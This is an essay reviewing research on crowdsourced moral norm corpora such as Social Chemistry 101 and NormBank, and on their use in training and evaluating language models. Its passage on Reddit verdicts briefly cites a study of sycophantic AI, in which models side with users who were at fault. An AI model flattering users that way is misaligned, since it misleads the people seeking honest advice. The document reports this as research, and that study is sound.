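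A gain of 0.0036 from a single training run could easily be chance, and Zeng and Mai did not treat their results as conclusive. The test also measured consistency, so a model that endorsed bad values and acted on them would score well. The experiment shows that some researchers still consider Social Chemistry 101 worth training on, but it provides almost no evidence that the training helps.

The Moral Integrity Corpus has produced larger gains. In *Pragmatic Inference for Improving Social Reasoning Generalization in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters to predict whether the corpus's workers would agree with a chatbot's reply, disagree with it or be neutral. They used only the 26% of examples on which all the workers had given the same answer.

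Models trained on these labels alone had accuracies between 15% and 50%, while guessing would have been right about a third of the time. The scores far below chance suggest that some of the models had trouble with the task itself, not just the norms.

Liu and colleagues got much better results when they added explanations. They gave DeepSeek, a much larger model, the workers' judgment and had it explain what actions the reply mentions, what their consequences would be, which moral foundations they uphold or violate, and why the judgment follows. The small models reached 69% to 77% when trained on these explanations, and 63% to 67% when trained on more generic step-by-step reasoning, also from DeepSeek.

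DeepSeek itself matched the workers only 46.6% of the time when judging without help. This is the best recent evidence that a corpus can add something, because models a small fraction of DeepSeek's size agreed with people far more often than the model that had taught them. But some of DeepSeek's errors may have come from drawing the line between "neutral" and the other two answers differently from the workers. A few examples in its prompt might have corrected that, but the researchers reported only its score under direct prompting.

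Training on more of the corpus did not reliably raise scores. With explanations, Mistral 7B scored 70.4% after training on 5,000 examples, 76.0% after 10,000 and 69.6% after all 23,500. The two smaller models did not improve steadily either.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Diagnose and Correct Moral Errors in Large Language Models*, used a similar approach to teach models to rewrite harmful replies. They trained models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the Moral Integrity Corpus, again with explanations from a larger model, and tested them on other datasets. One contained replies that users had obtained by bypassing a chatbot's safeguards. After training, Qwen3-4B removed the harmful content from 91.2% of these replies, compared with 60.2% with prompting alone.

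Their results on social bias are harder to interpret. According to the text, models trained on the Moral Integrity Corpus scored best, but in the results table those scores are in columns labeled as models trained on a dataset of toxic language.

In both projects, people supplied the judgments and a larger model supplied the reasoning. Neither project tested using a frontier model for both, and all of the trained models were far from the frontier.

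Training on norms may also transfer poorly to situations in which a model has to act. In *NormGym*, the most effective training combined choosing actions with judging other agents' behavior. After this training, models completed their task while following the norm in only 13.7% of runs, up from 0%, even though the test norms belonged to the same family as the training norms. The trained models still barely revised their idea of the norm after seeing how others behaved.

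### NORMCRAFT

*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the most developed recent case for training on written norms, and it starts from a much smaller collection. It uses two models. The generator reads a user's question and writes the norms that apply. The responder answers the question with those norms in its prompt and needs no further training. For example, when someone asks for advice about sunscreen, the generator may add local expectations about clothing, which the responder then takes into account.

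Zhang and colleagues started with 610 norms covering 124 countries and regions. The norms were curated statements about cultural practices from earlier research collections, not rules from Social Chemistry 101. Claude Sonnet 4.6 turned them into 1,290 training examples. Each example describes a person who follows the norm, breaks it or has yet to act, and the generator has to recover the norm. Training Qwen3.5-9B, the main generator, took 37 minutes on one graphics processor.

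The main test used 483 questions from SafeWorld, a benchmark in which each question comes with a reference norm. Qwen3.5-4B wrote all the responses. Another model extracted the norms stated in each response and compared them with the reference. Coverage is the share of responses with at least one match. Faithfulness is the share of a response's norms that match, averaged over all responses.

| Source of the norms | Coverage | Faithfulness |
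|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | 31.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B before norm training | 72.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B with three examples in its prompt | 74.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B after norm training | 76.8% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 74.9% | 45.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 82.4% | 53.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.3% | 49.4% |

Having a second model write norms raised Coverage by 20 points before any norm training, and training added another four. Training mattered more for Faithfulness, where it contributed about ten of the 21.5 points gained.

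Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, found the reference norm more often than the trained generator did, but more of the norms in the resulting responses had no match. The trained generator has 9 billion parameters, so beating Opus on either measure is notable. However, a response loses Faithfulness for every norm that the reference omits, including correct ones, so the measure favors a generator that has learned to write few norms in the style of the references. Opus also had no examples and ran at a low reasoning setting. It trailed the trained generator by less than four points on Faithfulness, and three examples raised the untrained Qwen model's score by six.

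A human check cast more doubt on the need for training. Two people scored responses to 50 of the questions without knowing which system had produced each one. Responses that used the trained generator's norms scored 73.0% for Coverage and 45.8% for Faithfulness. Responses that used norms from the same model, given three examples in its prompt instead of training, scored 75.0% and 47.6%. With so few questions, the margins of error were more than ten points either way, so training could still help or hurt modestly. Both sets of responses scored clearly higher than those written without norms.

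Moral Stories was the test closest to rules of thumb, since its norms come from Social Chemistry 101. Zhang and colleagues had the generator infer the norm behind each of 1,000 stories, and a model scored the answers from 0 to 1. The generator averaged 0.798 before training and 0.831 after, but the untrained version averaged 0.852 when given three examples in the prompt. The trained generator's wording was closer to the human norms, so it had apparently learned more about how such norms are worded than about which one applied.

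Other evidence suggests that the training did not work mainly by adding norms to the model's memory. When the researchers looked up the most similar norms in the training set and gave them to the responder, Coverage on SafeWorld was slightly lower than with no norms. Either the training set lacked most of the norms needed for the test, or the search did not find them. The generator probably learned from the 1,290 examples how to state the relevant norm briefly, and drew on its pre-training for the content.

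### Small collections and small models

Zhang and colleagues also trained generators of five sizes on the same examples. The table gives each generator's results before and after training, on SafeWorld and on CultureBank, a set of questions about cultural customs.

| Generator size (parameters) | SafeWorld Coverage | SafeWorld Faithfulness | CultureBank Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 63.1% → 63.1% | 37.4% → 41.2% | 27.6% → 76.9% |
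| 2 billion | 66.0% → 66.5% | 40.7% → 47.4% | 48.4% → 76.9% |
| 4 billion | 75.4% → 73.1% | 47.3% → 52.0% | 69.8% → 80.6% |
| 9 billion | 72.7% → 76.8% | 43.4% → 53.2% | 67.7% → 81.6% |
| 27 billion | 80.5% → 78.1% | 52.1% → 55.0% | 75.0% → 81.3% |

On CultureBank, training added 49 points of Coverage for the smallest generator and six for the largest. Part of that difference again comes from format. When a generator failed to produce its norms in the required form, the researchers gave it zero on CultureBank but let the responder answer without norms on SafeWorld. If training mostly taught the smallest generator to produce valid output, that would explain why its Coverage rose so much on CultureBank and not at all on SafeWorld.

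Larger responders also tended to benefit less from the generated norms. All fourteen responders tested on SafeWorld improved, but none had more than 27 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions from school social studies, the 27-billion-parameter responder already scored 99.3% without the norms and fell to 98.9% with them.

These results support collecting small sets of norms to train small models. If a stronger model expands a few hundred well-chosen statements into training examples, a small model trained on them can compete with a frontier model on a narrow task. This is useful to someone who needs to run a model on their own hardware or wants it to follow the customs of a particular place. The method does not require hundreds of thousands of rules. Zhang and colleagues trained on fewer than a fifth of the 6,674 examples they had after cleaning.

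The case for large corpora rests mainly on Delphi, whose accuracy kept rising as its training set grew to the full Norm Bank. But part of that rise may have come from learning the habits of the crowdworkers who also labeled the test. On the Moral Integrity Corpus, increasing the training set from 5,000 examples to 23,500 brought no reliable gain.

The most relevant experiment for frontier models tested human preference labels rather than rules of thumb. Wen and colleagues trained two assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet, then close to the frontier, to be helpful, harmless and honest. One was trained with a reward model built on human labels of the quality that Anthropic uses in production, and the other with one built on unsupervised labels. They scored about the same on average, though the unsupervised one did better on chat and safety and worse on math and coding. If carefully collected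 human labels gave no advantage on safety in 2025, 292,000 rules written by crowdworkers in 2020 are unlikely to improve the general moral judgment of a stronger model much today, though nobody appears to have published a direct test.

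## The view that evaluation still needs norms written by people

Even if frontier models have nothing left to learn from the corpora, someone has to check what they have learned. The main argument for using human norms in these checks is that the checks can be circular without them. Suppose one model writes a set of norms, a second writes the references and a third judges whether the two match. If all three share a mistaken idea of what people approve of, the norms will match the references and the score will not show the mistake.

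Language models make some of the same mistakes. Three of them, for example, underestimated how appropriate Americans find it to read in church. The error was visible because people had rated the same scenario. It would have been much harder to see if one of those models had written the reference answers and another had been tested against them.

Suppose two models each misjudge 10% of a set of yes-or-no norms. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 18% of the norms, so one scores 82% when marked against the other. If they make the same errors, the score is 100%. Their accuracy is 90% in both cases, but the score depends on how much their errors overlap, which nobody can measure without an outside source of answers.

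Human references provide an outside check on models, although an imperfect one, since models learned much of what they know about norms from people. A human reference is evidence of what somebody approved of or expected, but it does not settle what anyone ought to do. A single worker's label may also be careless or eccentric. The reference has to come from a person, which is getting harder to guarantee now that paid writers may use AI, as Wu and Piper suspected some of theirs had.

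The argument supports using human judgments of some kind, but ratings, votes or advice would work as well as written rules. It therefore supports collecting human data more than keeping any particular corpus.

Researchers rarely state the argument, but most evaluate models as if they accept it. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar for the 2026 AAAI conference on AI, covers 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the ethical competence of language models. In 52 of them (75%), researchers compared a model's verdicts with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' labels or experts' judgments. The share that relied on human references may be somewhat lower, because some researchers have begun to use models for the reference judgments.

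### Three uses of a corpus in testing

The most familiar way to use a corpus is to treat its labels as correct answers. For example, *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) uses Social Chemistry 101's ratings of actions, from very bad to very good, as the correct answers for one of its three tests.

*Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (Kim and Flanigan, 2026) used 2,000 labels from ETHICS to study social pressure. Kim and Flanigan asked nine models a moral question, then asked it again with a claim that experts or most people favored one of the answers. They divided the rate at which models corrected wrong answers under helpful pressure by the rate at which models abandoned right answers under misleading pressure. On factual questions this ratio averaged 1.58, so the models gave way more readily when the pressure pointed to the right answer. On moral questions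 it averaged 1.04, which Kim and Flanigan interpreted to mean that the models did not distinguish helpful pressure from misleading pressure.

This result is hard to interpret because, before any pressure, the models matched the labels only 50.3% of the time on average, which is what guessing would achieve. If a model's answers bear no relation to the labels, the labels sort them into "right" and "wrong" more or less at random, and the ratio should be near 1 whatever the model understood about morality. GPT-4o scored 48.6%, while in Alizadeh and colleagues' study the much smaller Mistral 7B scored 67% on the benchmark's commonsense questions before any further training. The low scores may therefore come from the way Kim and Flanigan turned the items into choices between A and B. They called the labels an "operational normative reference" and did not present them as moral truth, but the ratio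 is still informative only if the labels measure something.

A second use of the norms is as texts for a model to match. Zhang and colleagues did this when they had NORMCRAFT's generator infer the norms behind Moral Stories. The model can answer in its own words, but this brings back a model judge to decide whether two differently worded norms mean the same thing.

Researchers can also use a corpus's situations without its verdicts. The test material in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) includes scenarios from the Commonsense Norm Bank with irrelevant text placed before them. The test measures whether the model's judgment changes, so the researchers do not need to know which judgment is correct.

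Some tests combine human judgments with scenarios written by a model. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) used a model to write new scenarios around actions from Social Chemistry 101, with instructions to keep the human judgment unchanged. This produces new wording with little effort, but the old label no longer fits if the model adds a detail that excuses the action.

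### Emotions and contested situations

*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) relies most on what is distinctive about Social Chemistry 101. Saim and Jiang examined whether mentioning a narrator's feelings changes how a model judges what the narrator did, especially where people disagree about the action.

Saim and Jiang looked for contested cases among situations from r/amitheasshole. They used workers' estimates of how many people would agree with a rule, on a scale from 0 (almost no one) to 4 (nearly everyone). They classed anything below 3 as contested, which gave them 4,678 situations.

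GPT-5.1 then chose one positive and one negative emotion for each situation and wrote two new versions, each adding one of the emotions in a short phrase. For "Buying a purebred puppy from a reputable breeder instead of adopting from a shelter", the narrator did this "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. Seven models rated the acceptability of the original and both new versions from 1 to 7.

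Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them, but the effect was much larger in small models. Qwen-3-8B's ratings rose by an average of 1.21 points with a positive emotion and fell by 1.15 with a negative one, while GPT-5.1's rose by 0.12 and fell by 0.24. Some emotions had the opposite of the expected effect. Remorse, for example, tended to make an action more acceptable, perhaps because it suggests that the narrator recognizes they did wrong.

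Whether a situation is contested is a fact about people, so a model could not have selected the contested situations without begging the question. It would have returned situations that it predicted would divide people, or those on which its own verdict wavered. Wavering verdicts are easy to shift, so a sample of the second kind would exaggerate the effect of emotion. *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements* (2024) has a milder form of this problem. Its Social Chemistry sample contains only situations on which the model had already given opposite verdicts for a man and a woman, so it can show which gender the model favors but not how often gender changes the verdict.

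The human scores served this purpose less well than the design suggests. A score of 0 means almost nobody shares the judgment, so the question is about as settled as one scored 4, yet Saim and Jiang counted it as contested. Most scores are also one worker's guess at how many people agree. One exception is the set of 400 rules with 50 ratings each in *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, but only about 100 of those rules came from r/amitheasshole.

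Emotions had a similar effect on situations with high agreement scores and on contested ones, and Llama-3.1-8B's shifts were larger on the high-agreement situations. Saim and Jiang took this as evidence that the effect is not confined to uncertain cases. But the two groups would also give similar results if the scores separated contested from settled situations poorly.

The prompt may also have encouraged the shifts, since models were told to consider how much acceptability changes "with emotions added". GPT-5.1 also rated variants it had written. The comparison with people used only four raters, on 100 situations. Their average rating rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones, but one rater's average fell by 0.26 with negative emotions while another's rose by 0.85. Four people are too few to show that humans in general lack the pattern, and all four shared the models'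 leniency toward remorse.

### Whether the models have seen the test

Social Chemistry 101 has been public since 2020, and much of its material came from public Reddit posts. If a model was trained on the items or their sources, a high score may partly reflect memorization. This problem, called contamination, is the most common objection to testing new models on old corpora. Snoswell and colleagues raised it about ethical benchmarks in general, because 66 of the 69 papers they surveyed used fixed test sets.

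Nobody appears to have measured contamination directly for Social Chemistry 101, NormBank or the corpora derived from them. Results for other benchmarks vary too much to provide an estimate. *What's In My Big Data?* (2023) reports that 67 of 82 benchmark datasets did not appear in the training corpora it examined. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) classifies more than half the items in 8 of 13 benchmarks as contaminated for the first Llama model.

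The closest measurement comes from Han, Song and colleagues (2025). In *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs*, they tested 21 models on four psychological questionnaires, including one on moral foundations. They hid the most informative word of each item and asked the model to supply it. Models supplied the right word 39% of the time on average, and GPT-5 did so 79% of the time.

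They also gave each model only a questionnaire's name and an item number, and asked for the item's text. The average similarity between the models' answers and the real text was 0.31, no higher than the 0.32 that a short description of the relevant trait would score. GPT-5 reached 0.56. Most models therefore produced text on roughly the right subject, while the most capable ones seem to have memorized much of the wording.

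The rule-of-thumb corpora may be harder to memorize than the questionnaires. The questionnaires contain a few dozen items that many papers discuss, while Social Chemistry 101 contains 292,000 rules, few of which appear individually anywhere else. But the corpora have also circulated in other forms, such as the merged training data described in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi. A hidden-word test like Han and colleagues' would be easy to run on the corpora, but it would need a comparison set of newly written rules, because a model can guess many of the missing words in sentences such as "It's rude to interrupt people" without having memorized them.

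Besides exact copies, training data can contain looser duplicates of benchmark items, such as paraphrases. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) warns that these are extremely hard to detect and may have arisen independently of the benchmark. Independent duplicates are especially likely with norms, since thousands of web pages probably advise readers not to betray a friend.

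In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) assumed that models train extensively on Reddit's r/AmItheAsshole. They had GPT-4o-mini retell posts without the forum's usual language, then asked it three times whether each retelling came from there. It suspected the forum at least once for 92.8% of the retellings. The posts were newer than the GPT models' training data, so the model was recognizing a type of story rather than remembering the posts. This is evidence of familiarity with the forum, but only indirect evidence that models have memorized the older posts behind Social Chemistry 101.

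Contamination is most damaging when a corpus's labels or norms serve as answers, because a model can score well by recalling them. It does less harm when the corpus supplies only situations. In the emotion study, a model that had memorized a verdict on the original situation would still have had to account for the added joy or remorse.

### Short items and fixed choices

The corpora's items are also very short. One situation in the emotion study is a single line about someone disowning their foster parents for pressuring a married couple to have children. Most people would want to hear more before judging it. Whoever wrote the line has already picked out the facts that matter. Snoswell and colleagues compared this kind of test to doing 99% of the work for the model and grading it on the remaining 1%. By their count, only one of the 69 papers gave models a raw stream of information in which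 they had to notice a moral problem, and only three tested whether models know when to ask for more information.

Fixed answer choices cause a different problem, which van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) measured in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*. They had four models judge dilemmas from Reddit by choosing from the forum's standard verdicts. They then gave the models the same dilemmas with no instructions and had another model sort the free-form advice into the same categories.

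On unaltered posts, the two methods produced different verdicts 55% of the time. Models blamed the narrator in 38.2% of cases when they had to choose a verdict, but in only 9.2% when they could respond freely. Some of the difference comes from how the free-form replies were sorted into categories, since two human annotators agreed on only 66% of the replies they checked. But the fourfold drop in blame is still large enough to suggest that a model's score on a labeled corpus is a poor guide to the advice it would give someone who asked for help.

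A more basic objection is that many moral questions have no single correct answer. Snoswell and colleagues argued that reasonable people disagree about most complex cases, and that different ways of combining their judgments give different "correct" answers. They would rather test whether a model's verdicts are reasonable, consistent and well justified. Their objection is strong against treating a majority label as moral truth, but has less force against testing whether a model knows what people think, provided the reference records how much they disagree. Testing for reasonableness also needs an outside standard, or models will decide which of their own verdicts are reasonable.

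### Newer human judgments

Researchers who take these objections seriously have mostly looked for newer and fuller human material, but they are still a minority. In Snoswell and colleagues' survey of 69 papers found by July 2025, 14 used cases from real life, 37 used artificial dilemmas, and 24 used staged everyday scenes.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva collected 2,939 posts of at least 1,000 characters from r/AmItheAsshole. They chose posts from January to March 2025 because that period came after many models' known training data. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write altered versions, and did not test it in case it favored its own writing. Small edits to wording or irrelevant details changed 7.5% of the models' verdicts, about as many as asking the same question again. Retelling the story from another point of view or in more neutral language changed 24.3%.

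The researchers measured these changes against each model's own earlier verdict, so Reddit users' verdicts did not affect the score. Reddit users contributed realistic problems, the third use described above. The advantage of recent posts is also temporary. Posts from early 2025 were new to GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but models trained in 2026 may well have seen them. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) notes that copies of new benchmarks spread quickly and are hard to keep out of later training data.

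Other researchers do use Reddit's verdicts as references. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) treats the top comment as a "proxy for ground truth" and uses 2,000 posts where the top commenter found the poster at fault. Model-written references would be a poor substitute there, because a model that tends to side with users might excuse the same posters.

Russo and colleagues kept every individual verdict instead of only the most popular one. Their dataset has 1,618 dilemmas from the second half of 2024 and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, they compared the share of people who found the behavior acceptable with the share of a model's repeated answers that called it acceptable. The two shares differed by an average of 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel of models from several companies.

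The panel's result supports the circularity argument because pooling different models removed little of the error, and only human votes could show how much remained. But the true gap may be smaller, because people judged the original posts while the models judged GPT-4o-mini's retellings. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results suggest that retelling a story can change a model's verdict.

### The Danish radio dilemmas

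Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) moved further from the old format in *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*. They collected 3,023 dilemmas from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio program on which a panel, usually of three guests, has advised listeners since 2003. In one, a man asks whether he may set a limit on his wife wearing headphones through family evenings. Because the program exists mainly as audio, models are less likely to have trained on it.

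The models received each dilemma as an ordinary request for advice and answered freely. A language model broke each answer into separate recommendations and marked each as advised or advised against. The researchers did the same with the panel's discussion, which yielded about eight recommendations per dilemma. A second model then counted two recommendations as a match if they involved the same actions in the same order, the same conditions and the same people.

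*Stated Agreement Accuracy* (SAA) measures how much of the advice the two sides share, and *Explicit Agreement Accuracy* (EAA) measures how often they agree about the options they both mention:

*SAA = agreeing matches / (model's recommendations + panel's recommendations)*

*EAA = agreeing matches / (agreeing matches + conflicting matches)*

For example, suppose a model makes six recommendations and the panel makes eight. Four pairs match, but in one of them the model recommends something the panel advises against. SAA is 3/14, or 0.21, and EAA is 3/4, or 0.75. The final score is the average of the two, 0.48.

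If a model gave exactly the panel's advice and each recommendation matched only its counterpart on the panel's list, SAA would be 0.5, because the denominator counts both lists. The average would then be 0.75, so a score of 0.57 does not mean 57% agreement. Each recommendation that the panel did not discuss also lowers SAA, even if it is sensible.

Mistral Small 3.2, an open model with 24 billion parameters, came first with 0.568. Gemma 3 27B (0.522), GPT-5 (0.521) and Gemini 3 Flash (0.516) were statistically tied behind it, and Odin Large, from a Danish company, came last with 0.484. Kostiuk and colleagues observed that Mistral Small gave shorter and more general advice than the larger Mistral model, which tended to produce long lists. Mistral Small may therefore have won more because of how much advice it gave than because of how well it understood Danish norms. The researchers did not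 test whether people judging the advice would rank the models the same way.

Models also did much of the scoring, and Gemma 3 27B both judged matches and was one of the models being scored. This is less circular than the case at the start of this section, because Gemma judged only whether two pieces of advice were the same, while the panel decided what counted as good advice. Human annotators found problems in 4.2% of the matching decisions they checked. Problems were more common earlier in the process, as about a quarter of the dilemmas they checked had a fault, most often a missing detail that could have changed the advice.

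Like the old corpora, these datasets compare models with what people say about everyday conduct, but they use verdicts or advice instead of written rules, and full accounts instead of one-line situations. Their participants are no more representative, since Reddit users choose to take part and the Danish panelists are public figures who may avoid controversial opinions on air. But the newer data can already serve some of the purposes for which researchers still use Social Chemistry 101. A researcher repeating the emotion study on contested situations could select them using the votes of about 32 people instead of one worker's estimate of how others would vote.

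## The view that the corpora matter as inspectable records of human judgment

Even if nobody trained or tested models on the corpora, they might still be worth keeping as records. Most entries were written or labeled by a particular person in a particular place and year. Anyone who doubts an entry can therefore, in principle, find out where it came from, count how many others agree with it, dispute it and get it corrected. When a model writes a norm, readers usually have no practical way to find out whose judgment it reflects, because the model's weights blend the influence of an enormous amount of text.

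A human-written entry is evidence that somebody made the judgment. Social Chemistry 101 includes the rule "It's good to work at home", which shows that at least one American crowdworker considered it a norm worth writing down. The same sentence from a model does not show that anyone in particular thinks so. The case for the corpora as inspectable records is still easy to overstate, because a saved list of model-written norms would be just as easy to search, and its compiler could note which model wrote it and when.

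Researchers have stated parts of this argument but rarely the whole. In the NormBank paper, Ziems and colleagues suggested that people could use the corpus's structure to "interpret, diagnose, and mitigate prejudice". *A Word on Machine Ethics* (Talat, Blix and colleagues, 2021) objected to Delphi on the grounds that crowdworkers can in principle answer for their moral judgments, but a model trained on those judgments produces new ones that nobody holds or answers for. That objection is also a reason to keep the original human judgments where people can see them.

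### What an auditable record needs

An outsider who wants to check an entry needs five things:

- *Source*: what the writer was responding to, and which parts of the entry a person wrote.
- *Date*: when the person wrote it.
- *Author characteristics*: enough about the writer to show whose view it might be, without revealing who they are.
- *Stated scope*: which people and places the entry is supposed to describe.
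- *A way to amend it*: a procedure for challenging an entry and recording the correction.

None of the main corpora has all five.

| | Social Chemistry 101 | NormBank | Moral Integrity Corpus | Commonsense Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | The situation and where it came from | The setting and behavior (GPT-3 wrote the behaviors) | The Reddit question and chatbot reply | Four earlier datasets, with many entries reworded by rule |
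| Date | November 2019 to May 2020 | 2022 | Published in 2022 | Depends on the dataset |
| Author characteristics | Group totals; individual details on request | Political and moral surveys | Political and moral surveys | Group totals, where the original papers gave them |
| Stated scope | English-speaking cultures in North America | English speakers in the United States in 2022 | Moral assumptions in chatbot replies, as judged by US workers | Mainly educated, white US crowdworkers |
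| Way to amend | None apparent | Recommended but not set up | None apparent | New labels for some of Delphi's mistakes |

Forbes and colleagues reported that 55% of the people who worked on Social Chemistry 101 were women, 89% were white and 44% had a bachelor's degree. But the public release does not include these details for individual workers. Two research groups had to ask the corpus's creators for them, the later one for the paper *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*

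Without these details, the legality labels are hard to interpret. For a rule such as "You shouldn't smoke weed", the right answer depended on the worker's state, since only some states had legalized marijuana. If two workers gave different answers, a reader who doesn't know where they lived cannot tell whether their states' laws differed or one of them made a mistake.

Workers' answers also varied with who they were. Forbes and colleagues found that, for the 400 rules with labels from 50 workers, women, people in more urban areas and people in Democratic-leaning states tended to estimate that more people would agree with a rule. These associations were small, and the researchers inferred politics from each state's voting record, which is a crude measure of what any one worker believes.

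The later corpora improved on this. For the Moral Integrity Corpus, Ziems and colleagues asked their 186 workers about their political leanings and gave them a short questionnaire on moral foundations. The quarter who leaned conservative wrote 22% of the annotations. The pool was therefore mostly liberal, but readers can see that and take it into account.

NormBank's creators gave all their workers similar surveys and released the results with the corpus. They hoped the surveys would help explain disagreements, but one of their own examples shows a limit. One person marked honoring one's ancestors as normal for Cambodians at Cambodian New Year, while another marked it as unexpected. Ziems and colleagues supposed that only the first person knew the tradition. A survey of politics and moral values could not confirm that, because it does not test knowledge of Cambodia.

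NormBank is also easier to search for possible prejudice than the free-text corpora, because it stores each condition in a separate field. Its creators counted 40,000 of 169,000 norms (24%) that mention an identity attribute such as gender, religion, age or social class, although their paper elsewhere gives the total as 155,000. Someone worried about how the corpus treats religion can review only the norms that mention it.

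Ziems and colleagues encouraged users to give "auditing control" over a norm to the people it affects. One of their own examples shows why. To illustrate how norms depend on culture, they write that people in an Islamic cultural context are forbidden from dancing in public with the opposite sex, a generalization that many Muslims would dispute. But users must decide who counts as affected and what happens when those people disagree, and nobody appears to have put the recommendation into practice.

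NormBank users must also accept a data-use agreement. They confirm that they understand the norms are not advice, and promise not to use them for purposes such as "mockery, discrimination, and hate speech". The agreement makes the corpus's purpose clear to researchers who download it, but people who later encounter the norms in a model's answers never see the terms.

The Commonsense Norm Bank is the hardest to trace because it combines and rewrites older datasets. Jiang and colleagues reported that they had no direct access to the original pools of workers, although their team included four of the five people who had created Social Chemistry 101. If someone challenged an entry, the team could not easily ask the worker who wrote it what they had meant.

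The Delphi project came closest to having a correction procedure. Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions that people had asked Delphi in its public demonstration, many of them about gender, race or other identities. At least three workers reviewed Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. The researchers added the new labels to the training data and kept the old entries, which the workers had not corrected.

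### From description to prescription

A few hundred American crowdworkers do not represent the public, let alone have the right to set its rules, even if a corpus fully records who wrote each entry. This matters a great deal if the entries start to serve as instructions, but little to someone studying what those workers thought.

The Commonsense Norm Bank records workers' moral judgments, but Delphi, which was trained on it, gives users a verdict. Talat and colleagues argued that issuing moral judgments makes a model like Delphi prescriptive, whatever its creators intend.

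Talat and colleagues also objected to treating the average judgment as the right one. In 1907, the statistician Francis Galton reported that the average of a crowd's guesses at the weight of an ox was very close to the true weight. They considered it a category error to expect the same of morality, because there is no measurement to check a moral judgment against. Prejudice against Roma people, for example, is the majority view in some parts of Europe, and they did not think that made it right. They described turning existing judgments into rules as "populism without democracy", because it relies on majority opinion but gives people no chance to debate the result.

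In their later paper, Jiang and colleagues answered some of these concerns. They released the Norm Bank as a record of particular people's judgments "without necessarily endorsing" them, and argued that starting from many people's views of simple cases leaves researchers less room to impose their own values. They accepted that a crowd can share a prejudice and, following the philosopher John Rawls, proposed that principles of justice should correct popular judgments where necessary. They also wrote that Delphi was not ready to be an authority on everyday ethical decisions.

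This is a better defense of the corpus than of Delphi. The demonstration's website carried a warning that Delphi's outputs were not advice for humans, but the answers read like advice. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* reports that the public submitted more than four million queries, and nobody knows how many users took the answers seriously. Jiang and colleagues also treated Delphi's denials that a group had a human right as errors, so they were judging the model by more than its agreement with the workers.

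The objection is weaker against keeping the corpora as records. Talat and colleagues themselves allowed that a diverse and representative set of judgments might be useful for describing people's ethics. The danger is that entries can lose the information that marks them as descriptions. "It's wrong to sleep around", a rule from Social Chemistry 101, sounds like an instruction unless the reader also knows who labeled it and how many people the labeler thought would agree.

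Some of that information seems to have been lost when Jiang and colleagues built the Norm Bank. They listed the parts of Social Chemistry 101 that they used, including the action, the situation and the judgment, but not the workers' estimates of agreement, which distinguished common opinions from fringe ones, or the label that separated moral rules from advice. One complaint from Talat and colleagues was that Delphi called it "bad" for someone with a soy allergy to drink soy milk, which is sensible health advice but hardly a moral judgment. The missing label may help explain that answer.

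### How norms age

Even a record that is clear about its authors and purpose can go out of date. Ziems and colleagues wrote that they had no data on how real-world norms would change relative to NormBank, or on how quickly NormBank would become unreliable. Jiang and colleagues also acknowledged that morality changes over time.

Some norms changed while workers were still writing Social Chemistry 101. Its instructions gave "It's good to shake hands with your opponent even if you lost" as an example of a social norm. Work on the corpus ran from November 2019 to May 2020, and by the end of that period American health authorities were telling people to stay six feet apart because of COVID-19. The rule about working at home could have meant something different in December than it did in April. The published dates cover only the collection as a whole, so readers cannot tell from them whether the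 rule was written before or after the pandemic began.

A corpus's age is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what is acceptable now, but less so for a historian, because a rule written in 2020 remains good evidence of what somebody thought in 2020. Researchers could also use an old corpus to show how norms have changed, by asking people the same questions again.

Relabeling the 400 rules that have 50 labels each would be a good place to start. It would take 20,000 judgments, far fewer than the original project, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat. The new workers would have to resemble the old ones, since Forbes and colleagues found that estimates of agreement varied with gender, education and where people lived. That is another reason to keep workers' details with the corpus.

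### Whether crowdworkers still write their own answers

Updating the corpora would mean hiring new crowdworkers, who can now have a chatbot write their answers. This is a bigger problem for a record of human judgment than for training data. A sensible rule may be useful for training no matter who wrote it, but a rule written by a model is false evidence of what a worker thinks.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) provide the best recent evidence on how common model-written answers are in crowdsourcing. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, they surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026, most of them in language technology and related fields. Of the 100 who had collected free-text answers from crowdworkers, 44 reported seeing answers written by a model. Among those with more than five years' experience of crowdsourcing, 60% did.

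These figures are shares of researchers, not of answers, and they could be too high or too low. Researchers worried about the problem may have been more likely to take part, while others may have failed to notice it. Most of the researchers' evidence was also indirect. Of the 44, 28 mentioned a writing style that seemed like AI, and 28 mentioned suspiciously fast work. Only nine had workers who volunteered that they had used AI. Velutharambath and colleagues concluded that there is still no reliable way to detect answers written with AI. Nine of their own 155 respondents admitted to using AI for parts of the survey.

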